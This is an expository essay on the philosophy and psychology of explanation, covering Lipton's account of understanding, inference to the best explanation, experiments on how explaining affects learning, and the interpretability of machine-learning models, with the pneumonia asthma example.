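Hannon's proposal still requires a reason to value understanding, because good explainers are worth finding only if explanations are worth having. He relies on the two familiar reasons, practical use and curiosity. He also thinks knowledge plays a larger part than understanding in everyday life. Someone looking for his car keys wants to know whether his wife has them, and usually doesn't care why.

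### The benefit without the explanation

Lipton's later chapter "Understanding without Explanation", published posthumously in 2009, identifies understanding with the "cognitive benefits" of an explanation, not with the explanation itself. The four benefits he lists are knowledge of causes, of necessity, of possibility and of unification. If understanding consists of such knowledge, we can ask whether there are other ways to get it. Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* compares understanding to heat, which we can get from burning wood but also in other ways.

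Lipton's example for causes is the backward motion of the planets. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it moves westward for some weeks. This happens because the earth, on its smaller orbit, overtakes it. Lipton wrote that he never properly understood this until he saw it in a planetarium. Someone who watches such a demonstration may learn the cause without being able to put it into words. Lipton thought that an explanation has to be explicit, so he counted this as understanding without an explanation.

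For necessity he used Galileo's argument that heavy bodies don't fall faster than light ones. Suppose they did, and tie a light ball of mass m₂ to a heavy ball of mass m₁. If v(m) is the speed at which a body of mass m falls after a given time, then

v(m₁ + m₂) < v(m₁), because the slower ball holds the faster one back

v(m₁ + m₂) > v(m₁), because the two balls together are heavier than the heavy one.

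These can't both be true, so heavier bodies do not fall faster. Lipton said the argument lets us see that acceleration *must* be independent of mass. But he didn't count it as an explanation, because it works by deriving a contradiction from the opposite assumption and gives no direct reason why mass makes no difference.

The example for possibility is a boxing match between Able and Baker. Baker is a much better boxer but has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round. Instead, Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton held that knowing about the agreement helps us understand why Able won, even though the agreement didn't cause his victory, because we then know he would have won anyway.

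For unification, Lipton drew on Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists learn from model problems, which Kuhn called exemplars. A student who has learned how to analyze a pendulum may see that she can analyze a ball rolling back and forth in a bowl in much the same way. She knows by analogy that the two belong together, but she may not be able to state what they have in common.

### Does explanation still set the standard?

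Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, rejects Lipton's conclusion, at least for science. He holds that understanding why something occurs means grasping a correct explanation of it. Hannon takes the same view of the boxing match. If we know only about the agreement and someone asks how Baker lost, we will probably say that he lost on purpose, which is false. Hannon thinks we would mistakenly believe we understood. This is convincing if the question is why Able actually won. But we do know why Baker was not going to win, which is useful to anyone about to bet on him.

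Hannon accepts that a planetarium can give people understanding, but he thinks it does so by putting them in a position to explain. If a viewer can't form even a rough idea that the earth overtakes Mars, Hannon would say she hasn't understood why Mars seems to turn back. A person who can't speak may still be able to explain something to himself.

Khalifa takes a milder position, accepting that Lipton's cases are cases of understanding but arguing that explanation is still the ideal by which we should judge them. He argues that knowing a correct explanation always gives some understanding, whereas the alternatives do so only sometimes. For example, we can validly deduce that the sky is blue from "either the sky is blue or unicorns exist" and "unicorns do not exist", but this doesn't help us understand why it is blue. (Khalifa's own version uses a fact from particle physics.) He also claims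 that whenever someone understands something without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give them all of that understanding and more.

Khalifa applies this to Galileo. Someone who thinks heavy bodies fall faster is offering mass as a possible explanation of how fast things fall, and Galileo shows that this explanation is wrong. Khalifa calls knowledge of which explanations are wrong *critical information*. Anyone who knows the right explanation must have it too, since a person who can't rule out the rivals has only made a lucky guess. So whoever knows the right explanation knows both what Galileo's argument shows and what does determine the acceleration.

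Someone who knows that heavy and light balls fall at the same rate can learn why from Newton's physics. The earth pulls on a body of mass m with a force mg, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the body accelerates at mg/m, which is g whatever its mass. A ball with twice the mass is pulled with twice the force, but it needs twice the force to accelerate at the same rate. The theory also lets us work out what would change that rate, such as dropping the balls on the moon.

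Lipton could object that Khalifa has left out necessity. Under Newton's law, the pull is proportional to mass, but the law doesn't show that it had to be. Galileo's argument at least suggests a reason, since it would be strange if two equal balls falling side by side sped up because someone tied a thread between them. Khalifa replies that refuting the rival view matters more to Galileo's understanding than the necessity does. He also notes that several philosophers think the argument shows only that the rival view is implausible, not impossible.

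Khalifa could also add Galileo's reasoning to Newton's explanation, so that anyone who knows the explanation has both. But if we can always improve an explanation by adding whatever the alternative taught us, it isn't surprising that a better one always exists. He does something similar with the planetarium, imagining a second viewer who understands everything the first one does and can also put it into words. His claim may well be true, but it doesn't show that people should look for an explanation first, or that an explanation would have taught them as much as the planetarium did.

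### Must be so, is so, or doesn't depend on it

Critics have also objected that understanding why something *must* be so is different from understanding why it actually *is* so in a particular case. Wilkenfeld (2023), in *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually*, defends Lipton. He argues that we can sometimes easily understand an actual event by knowing why it had to happen, and that at least some current theories of understanding support this. In a well-known example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children. Anyone who knows that 23 is not divisible by three understands why she failed this time, as well as why she always would. The example makes Wilkenfeld's claim plausible, but Lange counts the indivisibility as a non-causal explanation, so the example doesn't show that we can understand something with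 no explanation at all.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén thinks necessity has little to do with Galileo's case. He distinguishes understanding a *phenomenon*, such as falling bodies, from understanding *why* something is so. On his account, we understand a phenomenon if we grasp a good enough model of what it depends on and what depends on it. We understand it better as the model becomes more accurate and more comprehensive. A comprehensive model also includes what the phenomenon does *not* depend on, which is what Galileo's argument adds.

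Dellsén supports this with a case that involves no necessity. The sun and the moon look almost the same size in the sky, and generations of astronomers suspected a connection, but there isn't one. The sun's diameter is about 400 times the moon's, and the sun is also about 400 times as far away. Learning that the two apparent sizes are independent doesn't show us that anything had to be so, since they could have been connected, but it does help us understand them better.

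His account also covers facts that have no explanation. The strength of the electromagnetic force depends on a constant of about 1/137, and physicists know its value only by measuring it. Suppose nothing explains this value. A physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than one who was still looking for an explanation, even though she could not explain the value.

This seems the most accurate description of what Galileo achieved, because learning that weight doesn't matter is progress in understanding how things fall, even for someone who can't yet say what does matter. But this description only partly supports Lipton, who claimed that Galileo understood *why* acceleration is independent of mass. Dellsén denies this because he thinks that understanding why something is so does require an explanation.

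### If Lipton is right

If understanding is the benefit and explanation is only one source of it, we should look for understanding from any source. A teacher choosing between a written explanation of the planets' motion and a working model should ask which will leave her students knowing more about what causes the motion, what had to happen, what else could have happened, and how it fits with other things they know. Khalifa could agree, since he doesn't deny that models and demonstrations give understanding.

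Explanations would still have an advantage beyond their benefits to any one person, because they let people share and check what they understand. Lipton mentions scientists who come to understand a complicated machine by becoming expert at using it, though they may be unable to say what they know about its causes. Such a scientist may understand the machine as well as anyone, but she can't easily pass that understanding on to her successor, and her colleagues have no explanation to check.

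## Does explaining help us find out what is true?

Besides giving people understanding, explanations can help them decide what to believe. Peter Lipton calls this benefit *inference* and counts it as an instrumental good.

### Which hypothesis would explain the evidence best?

In one of Lipton's examples, a detective finds fingerprints and blood stains at a crime scene. He infers that Moriarty did it, because Moriarty's guilt would explain this evidence better than anyone else's would. Lipton points out that this reasoning isn't deduction, though Sherlock Holmes called it that. The evidence doesn't logically rule out another culprit, because Moriarty might have cut his hand on a glass while visiting that afternoon, and the gardener might have committed the crime later, wearing gloves.

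Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*, a name Gilbert Harman gave it in 1965. The detective supposes in turn that each suspect is guilty, asks how well that would explain the prints and the blood, and accepts the best explanation. He has to work with suppositions because only the real culprit's guilt actually explains the evidence, and he doesn't yet know who the culprit is.

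Lipton thinks we often decide which hypotheses are true by asking how well they would explain things, rather than deciding first and explaining afterwards. This goes further than the idea of a self-evidencing explanation. A galaxy's red shift is evidence that the galaxy is receding, and Lipton adds that it is evidence *because* the recession would explain it. Darwin argued for natural selection in the same way. His observations did not entail it, but it would explain them better than its rivals would.

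If most explanations cite causes, asking what would best explain the evidence is a way of looking for causes. Lipton suggests this is one reason people keep asking why.

### Lovely explanations and likely ones

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton distinguishes two senses of "best". A *likely* explanation is probably true, while a *lovely* one would give us a lot of understanding if it were true. Douglas illustrates the difference with a rise in global temperature. "Something in the planet's conditions is changing" is very likely, but it explains almost nothing. "Greenhouse gases are trapping more infrared radiation" is more likely to be wrong because it is more specific, but it would explain much more. The medical student's answer about opium is also likely but unlovely. A conspiracy theory that traces a hundred news stories to one secret plot may be lovely but very unlikely.

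If "best" meant "likeliest", the detective would be following the rule "believe the most probable explanation", which doesn't help him work out which explanation that is. Lipton therefore needs the bolder claim that we use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its likeliness. The detective can judge how much of the evidence each suspect's guilt would explain, and in how much detail, before he has any idea how likely each suspect is to be guilty.

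### Why should the lovelier hypothesis be the truer?

Nothing seems to guarantee that the world suits our taste in explanations. Lipton called this Voltaire's objection, after the writer who mocked the belief that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

According to Douglas, Lipton's arguments that lovely explanations are a good guide to the truth are incomplete, as Lipton admits. At most, they show that inference to the best explanation is no worse off than other inductive reasoning, which can't prove its conclusions either. For example, nobody can prove from past cold winters that next winter will be cold. This doesn't give us a reason to prefer a lovely hypothesis to a plain one. Lipton also says that he is mainly describing how people reason, while Douglas wants to know whether they should reason that way.

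Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, offer a better reason, which is that some of the qualities that make an explanation lovely also make it probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation E given some facts x₁, x₂ and so on is proportional to two things multiplied together: how probable E was beforehand, and how probable E makes the facts. If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

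log p(E | x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | E) + log [ p(x | E) / Π p(xᵢ | E) ] + log p(E) + constant

The first term, *descriptiveness*, measures how well E predicts each fact separately. The second, *co-explanation*, measures how much better E predicts the facts together than one at a time. The third is the prior probability, in which they include simplicity.

For example, suppose that two lamps in a house are both out tonight. One explanation is that each has its own fault, which puts it out one night in ten. Another is that they share a loose connection, which puts both out one night in ten. Both explanations predict each lamp separately equally well, with a probability of 0.1. But separate faults would put both lamps out on only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of nights, while the loose connection would do so on 0.1. The loose connection is therefore ten times better supported because it links the two facts. If it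 was a hundred times less probable than separate faults to begin with, though, separate faults are still ten times more probable.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists give too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity. A conspiracy theory connects everything, but only by assuming an elaborate set of hidden events that was very improbable to begin with.

This answers the objection for the kind of loveliness that consists in making the facts more probable. It is a weaker answer for simplicity, because Bayes' rule does not determine which explanations should have high prior probabilities. Sometimes we can work that out. If two independent diseases each affect one person in a hundred, only one person in ten thousand has both, so we have good reason to suspect one disease before two. It is much less clear that a similar argument shows that an elegant theory in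 physics is more probable than a clumsy one.

### The best of a bad lot

Even if we rank hypotheses perfectly, we can only rank the ones we have thought of. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen objected that the best of them may be "the best of a bad lot". If a detective suspects only Moriarty, the gardener and the butler, but the victim's nephew did it, then the best explanation on his list is false.

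Douglas notes that opponents of scientific realism appeal to history. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, burning by the escape of a substance called phlogiston, and the movement of light by an aether that fills space. All three explanations were wrong, though they were probably the best anyone had at the time.

The detective could make sure his list includes a true hypothesis by adding "somebody else did it". But that hypothesis doesn't explain why Moriarty's fingerprints are on the window, so a detective who picks the best explanation would never choose it, even when it is true.

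Lipton's main reply, in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), is that van Fraassen can't easily grant that scientists rank hypotheses reliably while denying that they have any tendency to find true ones. Scientists rank hypotheses using background theories, for instance about how their instruments work. If those theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable. But scientists also chose the background theories by ranking the candidates they had. So if their rankings are reliable now, some of those earlier sets of candidates must have contained something close to the truth.

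This is a good reply to someone who grants that the rankings are reliable, but a more thorough sceptic could deny that they are. The reply also doesn't show that the culprit is on the detective's list. He can reasonably conclude that Moriarty is a better suspect than the butler, but how confident he should be that Moriarty did it depends on how hard he has looked for other suspects.

*Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* reports an experiment that separated thinking of the right hypothesis from judging it once it is available, and finds that explaining helps people generate hypotheses. If so, explaining can improve the set of hypotheses people choose from, as well as help them choose.

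### Loveliness as a sign that a hypothesis is testable

Douglas thinks that if a hypothesis is lovely, we should infer that we can test it well, not that it is true. The greenhouse explanation is specific enough that scientists can build models of the planet from it and compare them with measurements, whereas "Something is changing" is compatible with almost any measurement. A lovely hypothesis is therefore worth investigating, even though the research may show that it is false.

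She contrasts this with Kipling's stories about how the leopard got its spots and the elephant its trunk. These causal stories are enjoyable, but it is unclear what else we should expect if they were true, such as whether other animals should grow trunks too. We get either no prediction from them or one that quickly fails.

Testing also guards against our skill at making theories fit what we already know. Douglas accepts Lipton's argument that a successful prediction counts for more than a fact the scientist already knew when she built her theory. She might have fudged the theory to fit a known fact, perhaps without noticing, but she could not have fudged it to fit a result she didn't yet have. Suppose the detective predicts that if Moriarty is guilty, the missing key will be in Moriarty's desk, and then finds it there. This should impress a jury more than a story that the detective adjusted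 each time new evidence came in.

Douglas's advice is sound, but it doesn't fully replace inference to the best explanation. A court may have to reach a verdict when nobody can find any more evidence. And even when a hypothesis has passed many tests, we need a reason to believe it. The obvious reason is that the hypothesis being true, or nearly true, would best explain why it passed. So we still have to make the inference, but following her advice improves it by having us wait for better evidence.

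### What explaining does for learners

Psychologists can measure whether people who try to explain things discover more. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, used pictures of eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so body shape sorted 75 per cent of the robots correctly. A subtler rule, based on their feet, sorted all of them. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' were flat.

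In the first experiment, 150 people looked at each robot for 50 seconds. Half typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of it. Everyone then sorted new robots and said how they thought glorps and drents differed. In two further experiments, the comparison groups said their thoughts aloud or studied however they liked.

| Experiment | Task | People | Used the foot rule (100%) | Used the body rule (75%) |
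|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain | 75 | 26 | 14 |
| 1 | Describe | 75 | 6 | 40 |
| 2 | Explain | 120 | 48 | 29 |
| 2 | Think aloud | 120 | 16 | 39 |
| 3 | Explain | 60 | 17 | 9 |
| 3 | Study freely | 60 | 8 | 19 |

The explainers did better in all three experiments, though most of them still missed the foot rule. In the first experiment the describers mentioned feet more often, so the explainers had not simply paid more attention to feet. But explainers more often used general words such as "pointy", where describers named the particular shape. The describers were better at recognising most of the original robots later.

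In the second and third experiments, Williams and Lombrozo told everyone that they would have to sort robots later, in case being asked to explain just tipped people off that there was a rule to find. In the third, they also asked how likely it was that a single feature separated the two kinds of robot. Explainers put the chance at 38 per cent on average and the others at 42 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

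Thinking aloud about the robots that broke the body rule did not help people find the foot rule. Eight of the 60 people who did this found it, as did eight of the 60 who thought aloud about robots that fitted the body rule. Of the 60 who explained the exceptions, 26 found it. So people seem to need to try to account for an exception as well as notice it.

In these experiments, though, people looked for a pattern, and a pattern need not be a cause. Pointy feet don't make a robot a glorp the way a virus makes someone ill. Legare and Lombrozo (2014), in *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood*, came closer to Lipton's claim by using a toy with five interlocking gears and a crank that made a fan spin. In their first study, 95 children aged three to five watched the toy work. Some then had 40 seconds to explain how it worked, and the rest had 40 seconds to look at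 it.

Next the experimenter secretly removed a gear and asked the children to choose a part that would make the toy work again. Later the children tried to rebuild the whole machine. Each task was worth one point. The explaining group averaged 1.04 out of 2, and the children who only looked averaged 0.49. Explaining did not improve memory for details that did not affect how the toy worked, such as a gear's colour, and could make younger children's memory for them worse.

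In a second study, the experimenters asked children an open question and grouped them by whether they offered an explanation. Again, those who explained learned more about how the toy worked. This is weaker evidence, because children who explain without being asked to may already be better at understanding machines.

Explaining can also lead children to causes they can't see. Lombrozo describes a study by Legare and colleagues in which a character chooses between two milkshakes, one of which has had something like a leaf in it. Preschoolers took the contamination into account more often when they explained the character's choice than when they predicted it, and their explanations often mentioned germs or "yucky stuff". The comparison isn't entirely even, since a child who explains a choice already knows what the character chose. But the result fits Lipton's idea that asking why directs people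 toward causes.

Talking about causes may leave less time for investigating them. In *Explain This, Explore That*, Willard, Busch and colleagues (2019) gave instructions to the parents of 65 children aged four to six at a museum's gear exhibit. Families talked more about how the gears worked when parents encouraged explaining, while children spent more time connecting gears when parents encouraged exploring. A child who never tries the gears has fewer chances to find out that her explanation is wrong.

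### When the pattern has exceptions

The robots had a perfect rule, so people were right to keep looking for one. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, asked what happens when there isn't one. In their study, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two kinds. For some people, one kind was always suited to cold climates and the other to hot ones. For the others, two vehicles broke this pattern. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so anyone could get a perfect score by memorising which colours went with which kind.

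When the pattern was imperfect, people who explained learned more slowly. After up to fifteen rounds of practice, 52 per cent of the explainers had never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. Explainers learned more about the features connected with climate and less about the colours, which would have given them the right answers.

A second experiment, with 164 participants, replaced the vehicles with ten imaginary people who rarely or frequently gave to charity. Age and personality predicted who gave frequently, but for some participants two people broke each pattern. Names and photographs identified everyone perfectly. Again, explaining led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions, and most of the extra errors were about the people who didn't fit. The explainers were still making them in the fifth and last round.

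Even when the pattern was perfect, explaining did not clearly speed up learning in either experiment. So the benefit seems to depend on the task, perhaps because the climate pattern was easier to find than the pattern in the robots' feet.

Williams and colleagues also mention a study by Kuhn and Katz, in which students who had practised explaining causal claims later tended to defend such claims by describing how the cause *might* work. They neglected evidence about whether the cause and the effect went together. For example, someone who can explain how a herb might cure headaches may forget to check whether people who take it recover faster.

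### One disease or two?

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested whether people treat a simpler explanation as more probable. Participants explained an alien's two symptoms by choosing either one disease that caused both or two diseases that caused one each. When the two explanations were equally probable, people overwhelmingly chose the single disease. Most still chose it when the disease rates made the two-disease explanation somewhat more probable.

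Lombrozo found that people answered as if they gave the single disease a probability of about 80 per cent and the pair about 20 per cent before looking at the figures, and then used the figures correctly. Suppose, for example, that in a population of 750 aliens, the single disease affects 50 and each of the other two diseases affects 250. If those two are independent, a third of a third of the population has both, which is about 83 aliens. The pair is therefore the better guess, by 83 to 50. Someone who starts by favouring the single disease by four to one would compare 4 × 50 = 200 with 83, and give the single disease a probability of about 71 per cent.

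Preferring one cause to two is reasonable when we don't know how common each cause is. But the participants had those figures, which already reflect how rare it is to have two diseases at once, so favouring the simpler explanation as well counted its simplicity twice. People who chose a simple but improbable explanation also later overestimated how common its cause was, which would make that explanation seem even more probable next time.

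Later studies mostly support the finding but limit it. According to Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), tasks that ask people for prior probabilities now provide direct evidence that they give simple explanations higher ones. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes two ways of measuring simplicity, counting every cause in an explanation or counting only the causes that are themselves unexplained. People seem to care about the second, so an explanation with three causes can still seem simple if one of them accounts for the other two.

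The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred the simple one most strongly when it traced two effects to one cause. They preferred it only modestly when the choice was between one cause and two causes that together produced a single effect, and in another arrangement they preferred the complex explanation.

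Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found that people may prefer everyday explanations that mention more causes. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests that people have learned that events like those in the studies often have several causes. If so, they were using what they knew about the world, as a good reasoner should. People may still go wrong about diseases. Neuroscience News reports on research by Vrantsidis in which people typically favoured a single disease even when a combination might have been more accurate. She recommends asking which causes nobody has mentioned.

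### Feeling that we understand

Explaining something can make it seem more probable even when the explanation isn't evidence for it. Lombrozo cites an experiment in which people explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and afterwards thought it more probable that they do. In another, mock jurors heard the same testimony in different orders, one of which made it easier to put together a story, and the order affected their verdicts. The detective, too, may feel surer of Moriarty's guilt just because he has told the story from beginning to end.

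People also overestimate how well they understand things such as zippers and helicopters. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found this effect and named it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Most of us can use a zipper and recognise its parts, and we easily mistake this for knowing how the slider makes the teeth lock. After Rozenblit and Keil asked people to write out an explanation, they rated their own understanding much lower. The illusion was much stronger for how things work than for facts such as the names of capital cities.

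J. D. Trout uses the psychology of overconfidence and hindsight to argue more generally that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Once we know how something turned out, we tend to settle on one explanation, even if we would never have thought of it beforehand. It then seems obvious, and we take this feeling as a sign that the explanation is right. After a bank fails, for example, its risky loans seem to have made the failure inevitable, and we forget that other banks made similar loans and survived.

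His argument is convincing about the feeling, but it doesn't show that explaining is useless for finding the truth. The children with the gear toy chose the right part more often, whatever they felt. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, trying to explain something showed people how little they knew. Lombrozo also cites a study in which readers who explained a text to themselves became better at judging how well they had understood it.

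Explaining raised people's confidence in the firefighter study and lowered it in the zipper study, but the two studies tested different kinds of confidence. A person who tries to say how a zipper works soon reaches a step she can't fill in, and learns that her explanation has a gap. A person who explains why risk-takers make good firefighters may find no gap, because it is easy to make up a complete story. She could just as easily explain why cautious people make better ones. Writing out an explanation can therefore show us that it is incomplete, but often won't show us that it is false.

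### When does explaining help, and when does it mislead?

The experiments support part of Lipton's claim that asking why persists because it helps people discover causes. They show that asking why can lead people to causes and patterns they would otherwise miss, but not that the habit has lasted for this reason. As Lombrozo notes, on many accounts discovery is the *function* of explaining only if natural selection or learning favoured explaining because it led to discoveries. A habit could survive for that reason even if it often misled people, as long as the discoveries were worth more than the mistakes.

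Explaining is most likely to help when there is a real pattern to find and the person knows enough to think of it. A beginner may do better to memorise some facts first, because she has no good hypotheses yet. Explaining is riskier when events are random or the sample is small. Trying to explain why three customers from the same town were rude may lead to a stereotype, and trying to explain a run of bad luck may lead to a superstition. But it can be right to keep a pattern despite exceptions. If a thermometer gives slightly different readings of the same water, a student who insists on explaining every difference will learn less than one who ignores the small ones.

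Often we can't tell in advance which situation we are in. It is safest to use explanations to come up with hypotheses, and then to look for evidence that we didn't use to produce them. The people who learned about the charity donors were told the right answer after every guess, but those who explained still made more mistakes about the exceptions. So besides having the evidence, we have to decide beforehand which results would make us give up the explanation.

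## What are explanations of machine-learning models needed for?

Suppose a model predicts that a man with pneumonia is unlikely to die, and his doctor asks why. She may be asking about the model (what in his record led to the prediction) or about medicine (why patients like him tend to survive). Answering one question may not answer the other.

People who call for explainable AI often don't say whether they want an explanation of the model or of the world. Researchers in the field usually mean the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted in The Next Web (2020), says that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

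### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. Given one patient who died and one who survived, they assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86 per cent of the time on one set of records, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

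The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern, according to Caruana's later account in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to hospital sooner, where doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. This early, intensive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

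Some invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die under intensive care but 20 per cent would die without it, and 10 per cent of other patients die on the ward. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 5 per cent risk of death for asthmatics and 10 per cent for everybody else. Both predictions are right, and will stay right if doctors keep treating patients as before.

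Now suppose the hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a risk below 8 per cent. All the asthmatics go home, and out of every 1,000 of them, 200 die instead of 50. In Pearl's notation,

P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) = 0.20

The model estimates 0.05, but the decision to send someone home should depend on 0.20.

Testing the model on more of the hospital's patients would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics among them also got intensive care. A model that missed the pattern would have scored worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, writes that a model that learned the pattern is fine for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer that only wants to forecast deaths under present care does not need to know why asthmatics survive.

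The model gave a patient a low score because he has asthma. This explanation shows what the model relies on, but someone who knew no medicine might conclude that asthma protects people. To see that the policy is deadly, we need to know why asthmatics survived, and the doctors explained that. But the researchers probably wouldn't have asked the doctors about asthma if they hadn't been able to read the rule.

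### A model that anyone can read

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that was both readable and slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared. It gives the patient a score for each feature, such as age or temperature, and for a few pairs of features, and adds them up:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + scores for pairs

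probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which brings the score to −1.85 and the risk to about 14 per cent. A doctor can therefore see how much each feature contributed to a patient's risk.

This model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. With the invented figures, asthma would contribute about −0.75 relative to patients without it, which takes the risk from 10 per cent to 5. A doctor could repair the model by changing that number to +0.81, which gives 20 per cent. But if every asthmatic in the hospital's records had received intensive care, she couldn't calculate +0.81 from those records and would need another source for it.

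Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but they say this needs investigation. We can know exactly how the model uses a history of chest pain without knowing why patients with that history survived more often. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the model causally, because adding or removing a feature and retraining could change how it uses the other features.

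### What people have asked of interpretability

By 2016, many papers claimed that a model was interpretable without saying what that meant or why it mattered. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) identified five reasons researchers had given for wanting interpretability. We usually train and test a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers, and he thought all five reasons arose from wanting something that this comparison doesn't measure.

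The table matches his five demands with the benefits of explanation in general.

| Demand | What the person wants to know | Corresponding benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether to rely on the model | Help in finding out what is true |
| Causal knowledge | What produces the outcome in the world | Understanding why, and hypotheses about causes |
| Transfer | What will happen when conditions change | Answers to what-if questions, and so control |
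| Information | What else the model can tell someone who has to decide | Understanding, whether or not it covers how the model works |
| Fairness | Whether a decision has acceptable grounds | Partly control, partly something new |

Trust is the least clear of these. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a good test is enough, and Zachary Lipton says that interpretability would then serve no purpose. If it means feeling comfortable with the model, an explanation may help, but the illusion of explanatory depth shows how easily people feel that they understand something when they don't. Lipton suggests that we may also care *which* cases a model gets wrong. We lose nothing by handing the job over to a model that fails only where people fail too, but somebody should keep checking a model that fails on cases people find easy.

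People who want causal knowledge hope that a model will suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. This is close to Peter Lipton's idea that explaining helps us discover causes, but the models only find associations. In Zachary Lipton's example, flu vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

He discusses the asthma rule as a problem of transfer, because using the model would change the treatment that made its predictions true. Credit scores have a related problem. Someone can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, but this doesn't make her more able to repay. As more people do this, the score becomes worse at predicting repayment.

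To illustrate the need for information, he imagines a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to send a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the advice may be good, but the student can't combine it with what she already knows. A diagnostic model might similarly help a doctor by showing her past cases like the present one, even if she learned nothing from them about how the model works.

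### Could we have these things without interpretability?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that we can achieve most of these ends by other means. We can aim at accuracy or fairness directly, and making a model understandable is at most one way to achieve them.

Many problems with a model can be found or fixed without looking inside it. A hospital that has bought a new X-ray machine can find out whether its pneumonia network still works by testing it on a few hundred new images with known diagnoses. If the network fails, an engineer can retrain it on images from both machines without learning what went wrong. An employer can count rejections to find out whether a hiring model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Even the asthma problem could be solved without looking inside the network. Caruana and colleagues mention retraining it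 without asthmatic patients, removing asthma from the data, or recording all the asthmatics as if they had died.

In philosophy, *reliabilism* is the view that we may rely on a process because it is reliable. Grote considers it as an alternative to explanation in medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He argues that a model's opacity is a problem only to the extent that it hinders efforts to make sure the model works beyond the data it came from or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. If he is right, we should check whether each model's opacity hinders either.

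In the pneumonia project, the researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they rejected the neural networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also have received aggressive treatment, so that the networks learned to rate pregnancy as safe. An account of what the model relies on can show us faults that nobody has thought to test for.

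The usual alternative to thinking of every fault in a policy is to try it and see what happens. With the invented figures, a trial that sent 100 asthmatics home would show that something was wrong, but about 20 of them would die instead of five. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get better data. So Krishnan's argument is weakest where the model will change what people do, mistakes are serious, and nobody can safely experiment.

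She could still reasonably reply that the researchers found the asthma rule in a different model, which had readable rules, and inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They could have kept using readable models to look for misleading patterns in the data and an opaque one to make the predictions. This would catch many faults, but not those caused by patterns that only the networks had found. The networks were more accurate than the rules, so they may well have found some.

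Reading a model gives people a chance to notice things they didn't think to test for, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted something they all knew, and they could easily have overlooked a false rule that sounded sensible. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and their paper shows only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

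Rejecting the networks also had a drawback. Logistic regression linked asthma to lower risk too, though the researchers could correct this by changing one number. But if it was less accurate overall, relying on it would have meant sending home some high-risk patients whom the networks would have identified. The better readable models of 2015 mostly resolved this dilemma for pneumonia records. They don't resolve it for X-rays, where the inputs are pixels and a doctor would learn very little from a score for each one.

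### Explanations for contesting a decision

A model's reliability may not be enough for someone harmed by its decisions. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* quotes Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, who asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

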